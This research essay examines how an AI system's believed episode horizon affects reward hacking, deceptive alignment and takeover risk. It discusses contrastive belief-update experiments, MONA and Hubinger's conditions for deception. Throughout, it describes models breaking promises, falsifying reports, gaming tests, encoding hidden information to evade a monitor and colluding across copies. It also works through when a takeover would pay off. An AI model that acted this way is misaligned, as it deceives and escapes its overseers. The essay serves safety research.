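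The same task can test the episode boundary. The agent gets 40,000 tokens in each of two sessions, and each session is graded separately. A script that takes 36,000 tokens to write remains available in the second session if the agent writes it in the first. An agent working by hand converts 8 files in each session, while an agent that writes the script converts 4 in the first and 40 in the second. Writing the script gives up four files' worth of reward in the first session, so an agent that does so either values the next session or takes both sessions to be one episode.

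Raising the later payoff helps to distinguish an agent that discounts steeply from one that treats the episode boundary as final, because only the discounter will accept if the payoff is large enough. But a large enough payoff also sways an agent that is only slightly unsure where its episode ends.

An agent might also write the script simply because the user needs the files converted. An agent that only wants to be useful would look like one with an open horizon. Ruling this out requires a test case in which what helps the user differs from what the grader rewards.

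### Instilling opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the clearest existing method for testing which horizon a model acts on. The method tests whether models do what their grader (whatever process scores their output) rewards or what developers and users want. The two usually coincide, so the researchers gave models false beliefs under which the two conflict.

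They trained those beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt. A model that was only told them would probably disbelieve some, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular kind of loop in code. It might also recognise the set-up as a test, as GPT-5.5 did in one transcript when it noticed the conflict between grader and user and sided with the user. The training worked as follows.

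1. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style.
2. A language model turned each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents describe what the authorities reward and never how an AI responds, so that the model has no behaviour to imitate.
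3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, about 20 million tokens in all, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each style appeared.

If R is the rate of style f, G the grader and D the opposing authority, the measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term comes from the copy that believes the grader wants f, and the second from the copy that believes the grader wants the opposite. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the second authority's. The design includes a second authority because of a problem in early trials, which instilled one preference at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must approve of EU law, and adopted the style. Højmark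 and colleagues call this belief transfer.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that they had trained to please a known authority. On short Python tasks, the gap favoured the right authority every time. For the version trained to please graders, the gap was 81 percentage points when the opposing authority was the user. Results were less clear for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training. They also tested a copy that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks it could pass by tampering with the tests, and the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points to 86. In a similar copy of another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

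The main results come from four checkpoints, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, from a run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between other authorities changed little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it then needed to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A test in which the model could falsify a report gave the same pattern.

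These results support only limited conclusions because the upward trend comes from a single training run and the tasks were mostly short and simple. The models often recalled the instilled facts when asked directly but failed to use them during a task, so the absence of a gap could mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or that training didn't instill the facts well enough to affect its behavior. Training on the documents may also have unintended effects on a model, and Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models before and after on unrelated prompts. They doubt that the method will keep working on models capable enough to notice that someone has edited their beliefs.

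### A proposed version for episode length

Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about what the grader rewards. A similar experiment on horizons would change models' beliefs about how much of their work a single reward covers. The design below is a proposal.

One copy of a model would learn from its documents that the grader scores each chat separately, while users care about projects that last for months. The other would learn that the grader gives one score for a month of chats, while users care only about the current chat. Both sets of documents would give the same information about how long the model keeps running and whether its files survive, so the copies would differ in their beliefs about the reward but not about whether the world continues. Both copies would then face the file-conversion task, in which writing a script means converting fewer files now but many more in a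 later chat.

| What drives the choice | Grader scores each chat, users think in months | Grader scores the month, users think in chats |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode | Works by hand | Writes the script |
| What users want | Writes the script | Works by hand |
| A long-term goal that the script serves | Writes the script | Writes the script |
| Habit, or beliefs that never surface | Same in both | Same in both |

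This test would separate a model that seeks reward within the episode from one with a long-term goal, even if both wrote the script before anyone changed their beliefs. If both copies write the script, a researcher would still have to rule out habit, for instance by making the script take so much effort that it isn't worth writing even over the whole month. A model with a long-term goal should then stop writing it, while a model acting out of habit would continue.

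The original model's believed horizon is harder to determine. If the original wrote the script about as often as the copy that expects a monthly score, that would suggest that it already had an open horizon. But training on documents can change behaviour regardless of what the documents claim. The early o3 checkpoint broke its promise less often after training on either set of documents, which Højmark and colleagues attribute to the documents' frequent discussion of honesty. Documents about episode length might likewise make a model give more weight to later chats. That would leave the comparison between the two copies valid, but perhaps not the one with the original.

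A second worry is that a model may not recall the instilled belief when it matters. Højmark and colleagues suspect that models use instilled facts less reliably in complex environments, and a belief about episode length matters most in long, complex tasks. A researcher could ask each copy how far its reward extends and also look for the belief in its reasoning during the task. If a copy answers correctly but never uses the belief, the result would be uninformative.

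The proposed test also can't distinguish a model that seeks episode reward from a deceptively aligned one, which pleases its grader only to protect a long-term goal. Both would work by hand when the grader scores each chat and write the script when the grader scores the month. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish models that want reward for its own sake from those that want it as a means, and this version wouldn't either. They do point out that a deceptive model has no reason to satisfy graders who can no longer affect anything it cares about. One could therefore train two more copies on documents that give the same episode length but differ on whether the scores lead to any updates. A model that wants the score itself should behave the same in both cases, while a deceptive model that believed the scores changed nothing would be free to write the script or do whatever else its goal required.

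## Safety arguments that need only the training horizon

Some safety arguments depend only on which results training credits to each of a model's actions. Developers can control this without knowing which horizon the model acts on. If the payoff of a long plan never affects the updates for the plan's early steps, the updates won't favour those steps because of that payoff, whatever the model's subjective horizon. MONA, Google DeepMind's method for combining short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval, relies on this argument.

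### How MONA separates a long plan from its payoff

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. They call a hack multi-step when it requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might block a camera and later collect a reward it would not have received with the camera unblocked. Such hacks are harder to catch than single bad actions, because early steps can spoil the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations that no human understands.

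Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to pick, in each state, the action a with the highest immediate reward plus expected later rewards up to the last step T:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,\pi(s_j)) \Big)$$

Myopic optimisation drops everything after the first term, which is the same as setting γ to 0 or the horizon to one step:

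$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \; r(s_i,a)$$

An agent trained only in this way gets no credit for useful groundwork. MONA therefore adds an approval reward, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \big)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval. The approval can come from a human, a reward model or a research project, but it must not depend on observing what the action led to.

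In one experiment, an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Its reward for the program is mainly the share of its own tests that pass, and the reward for the tests counts a tenth as much. For example, thorough tests might score 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, while the program might pass 70% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones.

| | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credited to the tests by ordinary training | Credited to the tests by MONA |
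|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Trivial tests | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

With identical rewards, ordinary training favours trivial tests and MONA favours thorough ones. The overseer only needs to like trivial tests slightly less, without knowing that they are the start of a hack. The agent's belief about where the episode ends doesn't affect the calculation. An agent that believes both steps are one episode may write trivial tests to make its later work easier, but MONA still gives those tests 0.08, so the updates will favour thorough tests if the agent ever tries them.

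Rewarding each step doesn't achieve this on its own, since ordinary training adds the step rewards together. In a 2025 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP, MONA co-author David Lindner said that people now usually use "process supervision" to mean rewarding each step while still optimising the sum. He also said that the usual training of chatbots on human ratings is nearly MONA already, because it typically optimises one response at a time.

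Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of the argument using causal influence diagrams, which map how an agent's action affects other variables. An agent has an incentive to control a variable that lies on a path from its action to its reward. For an ordinary agent, those paths run through every later state and reward. For a MONA agent, they include only the current state, the current reward and the approval. Farquhar and colleagues say that this agent doesn't "care" about returns from its future actions, but the theorem describes which actions the training objective makes worthwhile. A trained network could care about later returns and still take the actions that MONA rewards.

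A MONA agent still has an incentive to influence its approver, for instance by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well.

### Three experiments and an inconclusive one

The test-writing experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, on 649 training problems. The model could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Both training methods used the same rewards, and each was run ten times.

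The ordinary agents earned more reward in training than the MONA agents but did badly on separate, high-quality tests, where the MONA agents did better. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents tended to write the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, the test supplied a list that was already sorted, and the program returned its input unchanged.

Filan doubted that the short horizon fully explained this. If the overseer checks only correctness, trivial tests score as well as thorough ones, and nothing in MONA discourages them. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably gave more comprehensive tests higher scores even though its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that the agent didn't start out inclined to write trivial ones. Nobody had run a version that rewarded correctness alone. In such a version, an agent that believed its episode covered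 both steps could keep writing trivial tests without any update against it, so the hack could continue even though training never rewarded it.

In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

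Over five runs, the MONA agents scored roughly 0.4 and the ordinary agents scored higher, which they could do only by using nationality. The monitor gave both kinds average penalties below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply and the MONA agents' did not. The ordinary agents seem to have hidden nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

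In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid it, probably because the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. So the monitor can't be what made the ordinary agents hide it. Lindner also suspected that with stronger training, the second step of a MONA agent might learn to detect accidental traces of nationality in the summaries.

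The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a 4×4 grid. An agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both. They calculated approval from a policy that pushes in only one box, and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from 1 to the full 50.

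With a horizon of one step, the agent never learned to block the camera, and with longer horizons it increasingly did. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but some horizons still gave good results without hacking. Lindner mentioned 5 to 15 steps as the sort of range that worked. The safe range was longer when blocking the camera took more boxes. A developer won't usually know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to choose a cautious horizon.

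Farquhar and colleagues also trained small neural networks on the grid. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from their released data. The ordinary agent hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as the researchers intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent's rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath took these rates from the existing files and did not retrain the agents, so the figures don't independently confirm the result.

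Another test on the grid started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behaviour in about as many training steps as it needed to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. Training can therefore remove a long plan that a system already has, at least when the system constantly acts on the plan during training and doing so lowers the approval it receives. Both conditions may fail for a language model that would use its plan only in rare circumstances.

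A fourth experiment didn't work. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and encoded their spending limits in their opening bids, but they always returned to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the failure to the learning set-up. Because ordinary training didn't produce collusion either, the experiment gives little evidence about whether MONA prevents it.

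### When approval depends on outcomes

One way to estimate an action's future usefulness is to let another model finish the task and see how well it does. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. A frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and its score became the approval for the summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own second step, but it quickly learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen model towards the right answer, and the decisions again depended on nationality.

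Ordinary agents exploited the same weakness. Early in training, their summaries helped a frozen decision-maker almost as much as the agents themselves, so the first hack needed little coordination. Later, the agents became better than the frozen decision-maker at using their own summaries, which suggests they had developed a code between the two steps.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest method, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve actions that would help. A somewhat more permissive method bases approval on a prediction of the action's value if the agent carries on, made without seeing what the agent does next. At the other extreme, the overseer watches the whole task, calculates the return and reports it as approval, which makes MONA equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning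 and removes its benefit.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can be highly capable. If the approval equals the best achievable value of the next state, an agent that maximizes immediate reward plus approval at each step follows the best long-run policy. They present this as an advantage, but if the reward is flawed, the best policy under it includes the hack. In Camera Dropbox, an approver with perfect foresight about the rewards would teach even an agent with a one-step horizon to block the camera. MONA's safety therefore depends on the approver's foresight being limited in the right way, as well as on the short training horizon.

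Heath tested approval from imperfect learned models, again in Camera Dropbox. The approval was one classifier's estimate of how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, minus a second classifier's estimate of how likely it was to lead to the hack. The best version produced no hacking, but it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath attributes the low rate to too little training. An agent that has hardly learned the task has had little chance to learn the hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. The second classifier also needs labelled examples of hacking, whereas MONA is supposed to work when nobody can recognise the hack.

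### Hacks within one step and hacks by accident

MONA doesn't address hacks that take a single step. A chatbot that flatters its user earns its reward at once, and an agent in the test-writing experiment could write a program that lists the expected answer to each test. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty on long programs. Lindner advises choosing the longest step in which the model can't do catastrophic harm or set up a plan that its developers couldn't recover from. This also limits the damage Demski worried about, since a very capable system could do a lot within a long step.

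A short horizon also doesn't guarantee that an agent avoids long hacks. Lindner gave an example with two paths, one with successive rewards of roughly +1, −10 and +100, and the other with −1, +10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with +9, takes the second path and ends with −91. An agent that looks three steps ahead takes the first path. An agent with a short horizon can therefore end up following a long-term plan because the plan's first step happens to look good, and that plan could be a hack. Farquhar and colleagues think stumbling into a hack is much less dangerous than searching for one, but they couldn't prove this without strong assumptions about the environment.

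MONA can also limit what an agent learns. In the second game of its 2016 win over the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would struggle to learn such a move, because human approvers wouldn't see its value. Lindner still expects MONA to exceed human performance, since people can often recognise a good research proposal that they wouldn't have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, and suggest trying closer monitoring first. They are concerned about later systems that learn to defeat the monitor. An agent trained by ordinary means to make money might learn to send phishing emails, and then to compress its malicious code so that a scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would have to look useful to the overseer in itself.

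Developers could also accidentally undo the protection. If they train twenty MONA agents and keep the one with the highest final score, they select for whole sequences of actions, as the outer loops in Krueger and colleagues' experiments did.

### Approval that teaches looking ahead

AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to this whole approach in his 2020 post *Arguments against myopic training*. To give useful approval, an overseer must predict where an action will lead. An agent trained on that approval can learn to plan just as far ahead, as the software agent did when it forecast user growth.

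Filan put the objection to Lindner with an example from the post, about an AI that writes a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and approves it, foreseeing that the finished book will sell well but not that it will be propaganda in favour of AI. An agent that plans ahead can earn approval now by setting up a deception that succeeds only in the overseer's forecast.

Farquhar and colleagues accept the first part of the objection, because they want the agent to learn long-term strategies from the overseer, but they dispute that these strategies would be dangerous. Lindner granted that a deceptive policy might receive the most approval, but argued that training is unlikely to find it. Training changes a model gradually, so each small step towards deception would have to receive more approval than the alternatives.

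Filan responded with the example of an AI that makes chemicals and comes across one that makes its overseer slightly woozy and cheerful. The overseer imagines feeling good about the result and approves, and each slightly stronger chemical earns a little more approval. Lindner had no answer within that example, but said that it lets the future outcome affect the approval, which the designers of an approval signal have to prevent.

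The objection succeeds only if the overseer foresees the payoff but misses the trick. An overseer who doesn't foresee the payoff has no reason to approve the groundwork, and one who foresees both the payoff and the trick will disapprove. Lindner expected the problem to be uncommon when a person thinks an action through, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market, where some traders might spot a hack and bet on its success without mentioning it. Filan suggested it could also happen when the AI sets up a company or a program to pursue a goal and the overseer can check the goal but not the methods.

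The frozen decision-maker in the loan experiment was an approver of this kind. Its scores showed how well each summary worked but not that the summary worked by conveying nationality, and the agents quickly learned to exploit it. Approval based on a score alone is therefore vulnerable in practice. No experiment has yet measured how often human overseers make the same mistake. Random errors like those on the grid are a mild test, since people's mistakes tend to be systematic, and Lindner called the effect of systematic errors an open question.

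### How short training can still lead to long-term goals

Lindner agreed with Filan that MONA mostly addresses outer misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that training rewards. A model might also have a bad goal that training neither rewarded nor removed. For example, Farquhar and colleagues say that if developers instil a "character" in a model, it may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning doesn't encourage.

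Carlsmith's more general reason to expect long-term goals is that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model given five minutes for each maths problem could learn to want the problem solved, and that goal doesn't expire after five minutes. Making the model indifferent to what happens afterwards would take extra work, and developers may not know how to do it. A goal with no deadline may also be simpler, because the model doesn't have to represent when to stop caring.

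A long-term goal survives training as long as it reduces the model's reward only slightly. If a model spent its five-minute episode writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, it would earn less reward, and the updates would discourage this. If it simply solves the problem, it earns as much as a model that cares only about the next five minutes. Carlsmith uses "slack" for the extent to which training tolerates models that earn less than they could. With enough slack, a long-term goal can persist even if it occasionally leads the model to waste effort on the distant future. MONA doesn't rule out such goals, because a model with a long-term goal can take exactly the steps that its overseer approves.

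A model may also measure time differently from its trainers. Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode in calendar time, but a model might learn that it has 100 clicks, or a certain number of tokens, to finish a task. Training could pause for a week between two clicks without the model noticing. When the model is later deployed in the real world, nothing in its training determines how many days 100 clicks should cover. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that extend past the episode more likely. The same uncertainty affects the believed horizon, since even a model that wants only to finish within its allotted clicks or tokens must decide when they run out.

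Long-term goals could also emerge after most of training is over. A model trained to get gold coins may begin with mixed habits and impulses that favour coins, and settle on "as many coins as possible over all time" only when it reflects on what it wants. Some people have arrived at very long-term goals this way. Carlsmith gives the comparison limited weight, since many people never reflect like this and many who do still choose short-term goals.

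Training might lengthen a goal directly. Suppose a model wants to satisfy its curiosity during the episode and earns less reward as a result. If its curiosity extended past the episode, it could become deceptively aligned and earn more reward, so updates might favour the longer goal. But updates make small changes, and each would have to raise the reward. Extending the model's curiosity by a few minutes may not raise the reward if the model still couldn't escape modification in that time. Carlsmith compares this to slightly adjusting a few brain connections to turn someone who mainly wants to see their family this week into someone devoted to the far future. He doubts it would work but doesn't rule it out, because gradual improvement in very large networks often finds routes people didn't expect.

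Developers can train against some of these goals by offering a model fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode, and training it not to accept. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this approach before the model knows that it is in training. Once it knows, a model that wants coins over all time may refuse the trade because it expects developers to change its goal if it accepts.

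## Safety arguments that depend on what the system believes and wants

A model that turns down extra coins because it expects its developers to change its goal is reasoning about its own future. MONA and similar methods limit what training credits to each action, but they don't stop a model from reasoning this way. An argument that a system won't reason this way needs premises about what it wants and expects. Several well-known safety arguments have such premises, though people often defend them by pointing to short training episodes.

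### What deceptive alignment requires

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot on a 3×3 grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but it wants to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. The world runs for five episodes, and updates happen only after each of the first two. If the robot goes to B during training, an update makes A its goal, so it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and reaches B in the other three episodes. A robot that knows this will pretend to want A until training ends.

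Each episode lasts only a few moves, and the example doesn't require training to credit a move with events in later episodes. The robot pretends because of how many episodes it cares about. If it cared only about the current one, it would go straight to B and its developers would find out what it wanted. If it cared about the first three, pretending and going straight there would each get it to B once. Pretending is better only if it cares about four or more.

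Hubinger and colleagues propose that deceptive alignment requires a system to meet three conditions:

1. Its objective extends across parameter updates, the changes that training makes to it.
2. It can model the fact that training selects it for a particular objective, and it has some idea what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, either because training ends or because of something it does itself.

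A system whose objective extends only to the next update has no reason to influence that update, so it pursues its own goal openly. A system that doesn't know training is selecting on its behavior has no reason to give anything up now, because it doesn't expect its actions in this episode to affect its later gains. A system that expects the threat of modification to last forever gains nothing by behaving well for a while, so it either always pursues its own goal or never does.

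None of these conditions is about the length of a training episode. Whether a system wants something that outlasts an update depends on its valued horizon, and the other two conditions concern what it knows and expects. Short episodes are still some evidence about the system's objective. Hubinger and colleagues think training is most likely to encourage objectives that span updates when good performance requires them, for example when an agent's actions have permanent consequences across episodes. Short, independent episodes remove that incentive, but a system could still acquire long-term goals in the other ways Carlsmith describes, such as by learning a goal with no time limit.

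Episode length is weaker evidence about whether a system understands its training. Each thing a system learns about what gets rewarded can improve its score, so training updates may build up this knowledge gradually. A system can also work it out from its inputs. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that forecasts technology stocks. It might receive data on current AI methods and learn about its own situation from them. This could happen even if each episode were a single forecast.

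The expectation that the threat will end doesn't have to be true. A system that wrongly believes it has a chance to defect may be just as deceptive as one that is right. Hubinger and colleagues think it would be difficult to discover by exploration that updates can stop, so a system would have to infer this or start out giving it some probability. In the grid example, a small probability is enough. Suppose the robot gives probability q to updates stopping after the second episode, and otherwise expects them to continue through the fifth. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times if updates have stopped and once if they haven't. On average that is

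$$3q + (1-q) = 1 + 2q$$

compared with 1 for going to B at once. Any q above 0 favours waiting, because delay costs nothing in this example. If each episode counted for 10% less than the one before, the robot would wait only if q exceeded about 0.14.

Developers can't rule out the third condition by promising to train a model forever. Carlsmith assumes that developers will keep scoring and updating models while people use them, so a model may still face modification after deployment. He thinks the important question is whether a model can escape human control and recognise its chance to do so. A model that expects to escape one day has a reason to behave well until then, even if training has no planned end.

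### Whether an episode-reward seeker can meet the conditions

An episode-reward seeker that expects its episode to end before the next update doesn't care about anything the update could affect. It therefore fails the first condition for deceptive alignment, so myopia does prevent deceptive alignment in this case. Suppose instead that the system treats its whole deployment as one episode, and its developers update it every night. The updates then fall within the period whose reward it wants, so its objective extends across them, even if training never credited an action with reward that came more than ten minutes later. The system doesn't have to believe that it survives each update. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, an agent could care about the reward collected by a series of successors connected by updates.

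It could easily meet the other two conditions. Carlsmith assumes that episode-reward seekers understand the training process. Such a system could also expect the threat of modification to end once it controlled the computers that assign its reward.

To be deceptive, a system must also have something to hide. A system that wants B while training rewards A does, but an episode-reward seeker wants what training rewards, so it usually has nothing to hide. The exception is when it could get reward in a way its developers would stop. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point per task and could edit a record to give itself 100 points, after which its developers would notice and withdraw it. If it expects 20 more tasks in its episode, it edits the record. If it expects 500, it leaves the record alone and keeps working, perhaps until it can edit the record without anyone being able to intervene. In the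 second case the agent is deceptively aligned, because it behaves well now in order to pursue its goal later.

An open horizon weakens one reason for thinking that episode-reward seekers are less dangerous than schemers. Carlsmith proposes honest tests, in which developers truthfully offer a model high reward for bad behaviour. A schemer may refuse because it hopes for more power later, but he expects an episode-reward seeker to accept without weighing the present against the future. With an open horizon, it would have future reward to weigh too. Redwood Research similarly expects developers to notice reward seekers early, partly because a reward seeker's only chance to grab power is in the current episode. A system that expects its episode to last for months may be willing to wait for a better chance.

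Developers could make a larger offer, since they at least know what the system wants. In the coding example, any offer above 500 points would exceed the expected reward from 500 more tasks. But developers would need some idea of how long the system expects to continue and how much it hopes to gain by taking control later.

Training models not to accept these offers could also lengthen their believed horizons. If developers penalise a model for taking the 100 points, they favour models that expect 500 more tasks, as well as models that don't want to tamper. Redwood Research has a related concern that selecting against reward seekers may produce "influence-seekers", which want to remain in use and will give up reward to do so.

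A system's mistaken belief about the episode could be hard to remove through training. Hubinger and colleagues expect that once a system cooperates fully with training, its own objective has little effect on its outputs, so updates do little to change that objective. The same reasoning applies to the belief if it leads the system to do what training rewards.

*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list by researchers who worked on the contrastive-belief experiments, separates out instrumental reward-seeking, in which a model pleases its overseers now to accomplish something else later. According to the list, such models provide the strongest case for expecting reward-seeking to make a model harder to correct in training. An episode-reward seeker with an open horizon doesn't quite fit the description, because what it wants later is more reward. But it has the same reason to please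 its overseers for now, so the same concern could apply.

### Too little time to seize power

Carlsmith also thinks episode-reward seekers are less dangerous because a short episode may leave them no time to take over. Suppose it will be at least six months before any AI could take over or seize control of its reward. A system that wants only reward on an episode shorter than that has no incentive to attempt a takeover or help with one. It would also report other AIs that were planning a takeover if doing so earned it more reward.

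Redwood Research argues that taking over can be the best way to get reward only if the episode contains enough actions to carry it out, or if the system can collude with others across episodes. A system that receives its reward after building one training environment probably couldn't disempower humans before then. If it regards its entire deployment as one episode, taking over becomes a much more plausible strategy. Redwood Research therefore asks how long a system thinks its episode is when it has dangerous capabilities.

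The following example shows what the argument needs. A system expects its episode to last H more days, and a takeover would need T days. Ordinary work earns a reward of a per day, and controlling the reward process would earn b. The takeover succeeds with probability s, and if it fails, the system gets nothing from then on. If the preparations don't reduce the system's reward, a takeover is the better plan when

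$$s\,b\,(H - T) > a\,(H - T)$$

This requires H to be greater than T and s to be greater than a/b. The too-little-time argument relies on H being too short, so the odds of success don't matter. If H is long enough, the only protection left is the ratio a/b. When ordinary work earns 95% of the maximum reward, a takeover needs more than a 95% chance of success, but when it earns half the maximum, anything above 50% is enough. Carlsmith similarly notes that a system with a modest goal can often get nearly everything it wants without destructive power-seeking.

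If the system is unsure how long its episode is, even a small chance of a long one can matter. Suppose that preparing for a takeover reduces reward by 0.01 per day for 180 days, or 1.8 in total. If the episode continues past day 180, the system expects it to last another 1,000 days. With a = 0.5, b = 1 and s = 0.8, the takeover then gains 0.3 per day, or 300 in total. The system should start preparing if it thinks the chance of such a long episode is above 0.6%. It would have a reason to prepare even if it were 99% sure that its episode ends tonight, as long as it gave the other 1% to the long episode. The argument therefore depends on the system being almost certain that its episode is short, at least when preparing sacrifices so little reward.

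The argument also assumes that the reward is final when the episode ends. Carlsmith describes a model that wants nobody ever to edit the database entry that records its reward. Such a model would have a reason to gain and keep power indefinitely, however short its episode was. He warns that developers could encourage this by changing the rewards for earlier episodes, which they might do because later evidence gives a better measure of how useful the work was.

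A similar assumption matters when developers use a model to monitor another copy of itself. Redwood Research expects an episode-reward seeker to report the copy's misbehaviour, since covering it up would risk the monitor's own reward and gain it nothing. But the copy might promise to reward the monitor after a takeover, and keeping that promise would take very few resources. Redwood Research suggests that developers could stop the monitoring software from keeping the monitor's transcripts, so that nobody could train on them later. That would help only if the monitor knew about it and understood how it affected its reward.

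The system's goals have to stay short-term as well. Redwood Research thinks reward seekers are likely to be impure, meaning they also give some weight to other goals. Even a slight interest in long-term power could lead a system to undermine safety work when it is unlikely to be caught, because it might lose almost no reward by doing so. Its goals could also change as it thinks about them during deployment. Redwood Research expects long-term goals to have an advantage, since a system that wants only current reward has less reason to pass that goal on to its future self. Any change could spread between copies through shared memory.

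A system that seeks only the return on its current action faces a different obstacle to taking over its reward process. When one reward arrives at the end of an episode, every action gets the same return, so the system has the same incentive at every step. But suppose that a takeover would begin with action 1 and finish with action 40. At action 40, the system could assign that action the maximum return and would have no reason to reward action 1, so at action 1 it has no reason to begin. It could hardly take over in a single action. This obstacle comes from the system's goal, so it remains even if the system believes its episode is long.

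Redwood Research doesn't find this very reassuring. Once action 40 controls the reward process, it could reward action 1 while giving up almost nothing. The actions might cooperate if they cared even slightly about one another, or if they tended to honour deals that require little sacrifice. They might still hold back if each risks getting caught and all receive the same reward whatever they contributed. The later actions could try to solve this by rewarding each action according to its contribution, but they might judge the contributions badly. Redwood Research suggests that developers could use MONA to favour systems of this kind, though MONA won't necessarily produce them.

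Two other designs rely on the system's own horizon. Holtman's short-time-horizon agent needs a short believed horizon, which its planning software supplies by looking only N steps ahead. Boxed Myopic AI must value only its current episode's rewards and believe that nothing outside the room can change them after the door opens.

### Making the system sure of who it is

Some of these arguments fail when a system with short-term goals reasons its way into giving up reward now. Xu and Hubinger's proposed remedy in *Open Problems with Myopia* is to limit how it reasons, using what they call "dumb decision theory". They want agents that do the following:

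1. They always defect against copies of themselves in prisoner's dilemmas.
2. They always try to cheat on acausal trades, in which agents that may never interact each act on a prediction of what the other will do. The agent pretends to be the kind that keeps such a bargain, then breaks it, and it can't commit itself in advance.
3. They never reason about which of several agents, or which moment, they might be. They always think they know who they are.
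4. They never accept a counterfactual mugging, which means paying a cost now because an agent that would pay does better in some other possible situation.
5. They never turn themselves into agents that break these rules, and never create any.

*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the fourth rule with two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the agent +1. DEFERENCE costs the agent 1 and gives +10 to the agent in the previous episode. An agent that finds itself existing would seem to do best by pressing STOP. But it might wonder whether its past self is simulating it to decide whether it should exist, in which case pressing DEFERENCE would make its existence more likely. Similarly, a deployed agent might defer to the goals of its past versions because it thinks it owes its existence to doing so.

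Causal decision theory satisfies the first, second and fourth rules, and may satisfy the third. It breaks the fifth because in many situations a causal agent does worse than agents that accept such bargains, which gives it a reason to change itself. A commenter also thought the fifth rule would be hard to guarantee, since long-term values seem likely to prevail after enough reasoning.

Only the third rule is close to the problem of the believed horizon, and it doesn't solve it. The rule would help an agent that doesn't know which time step it occupies, but an agent with an open horizon would also need to know where its episode ends. An agent can be certain that it is in round three and still believe that round four belongs to the same episode.

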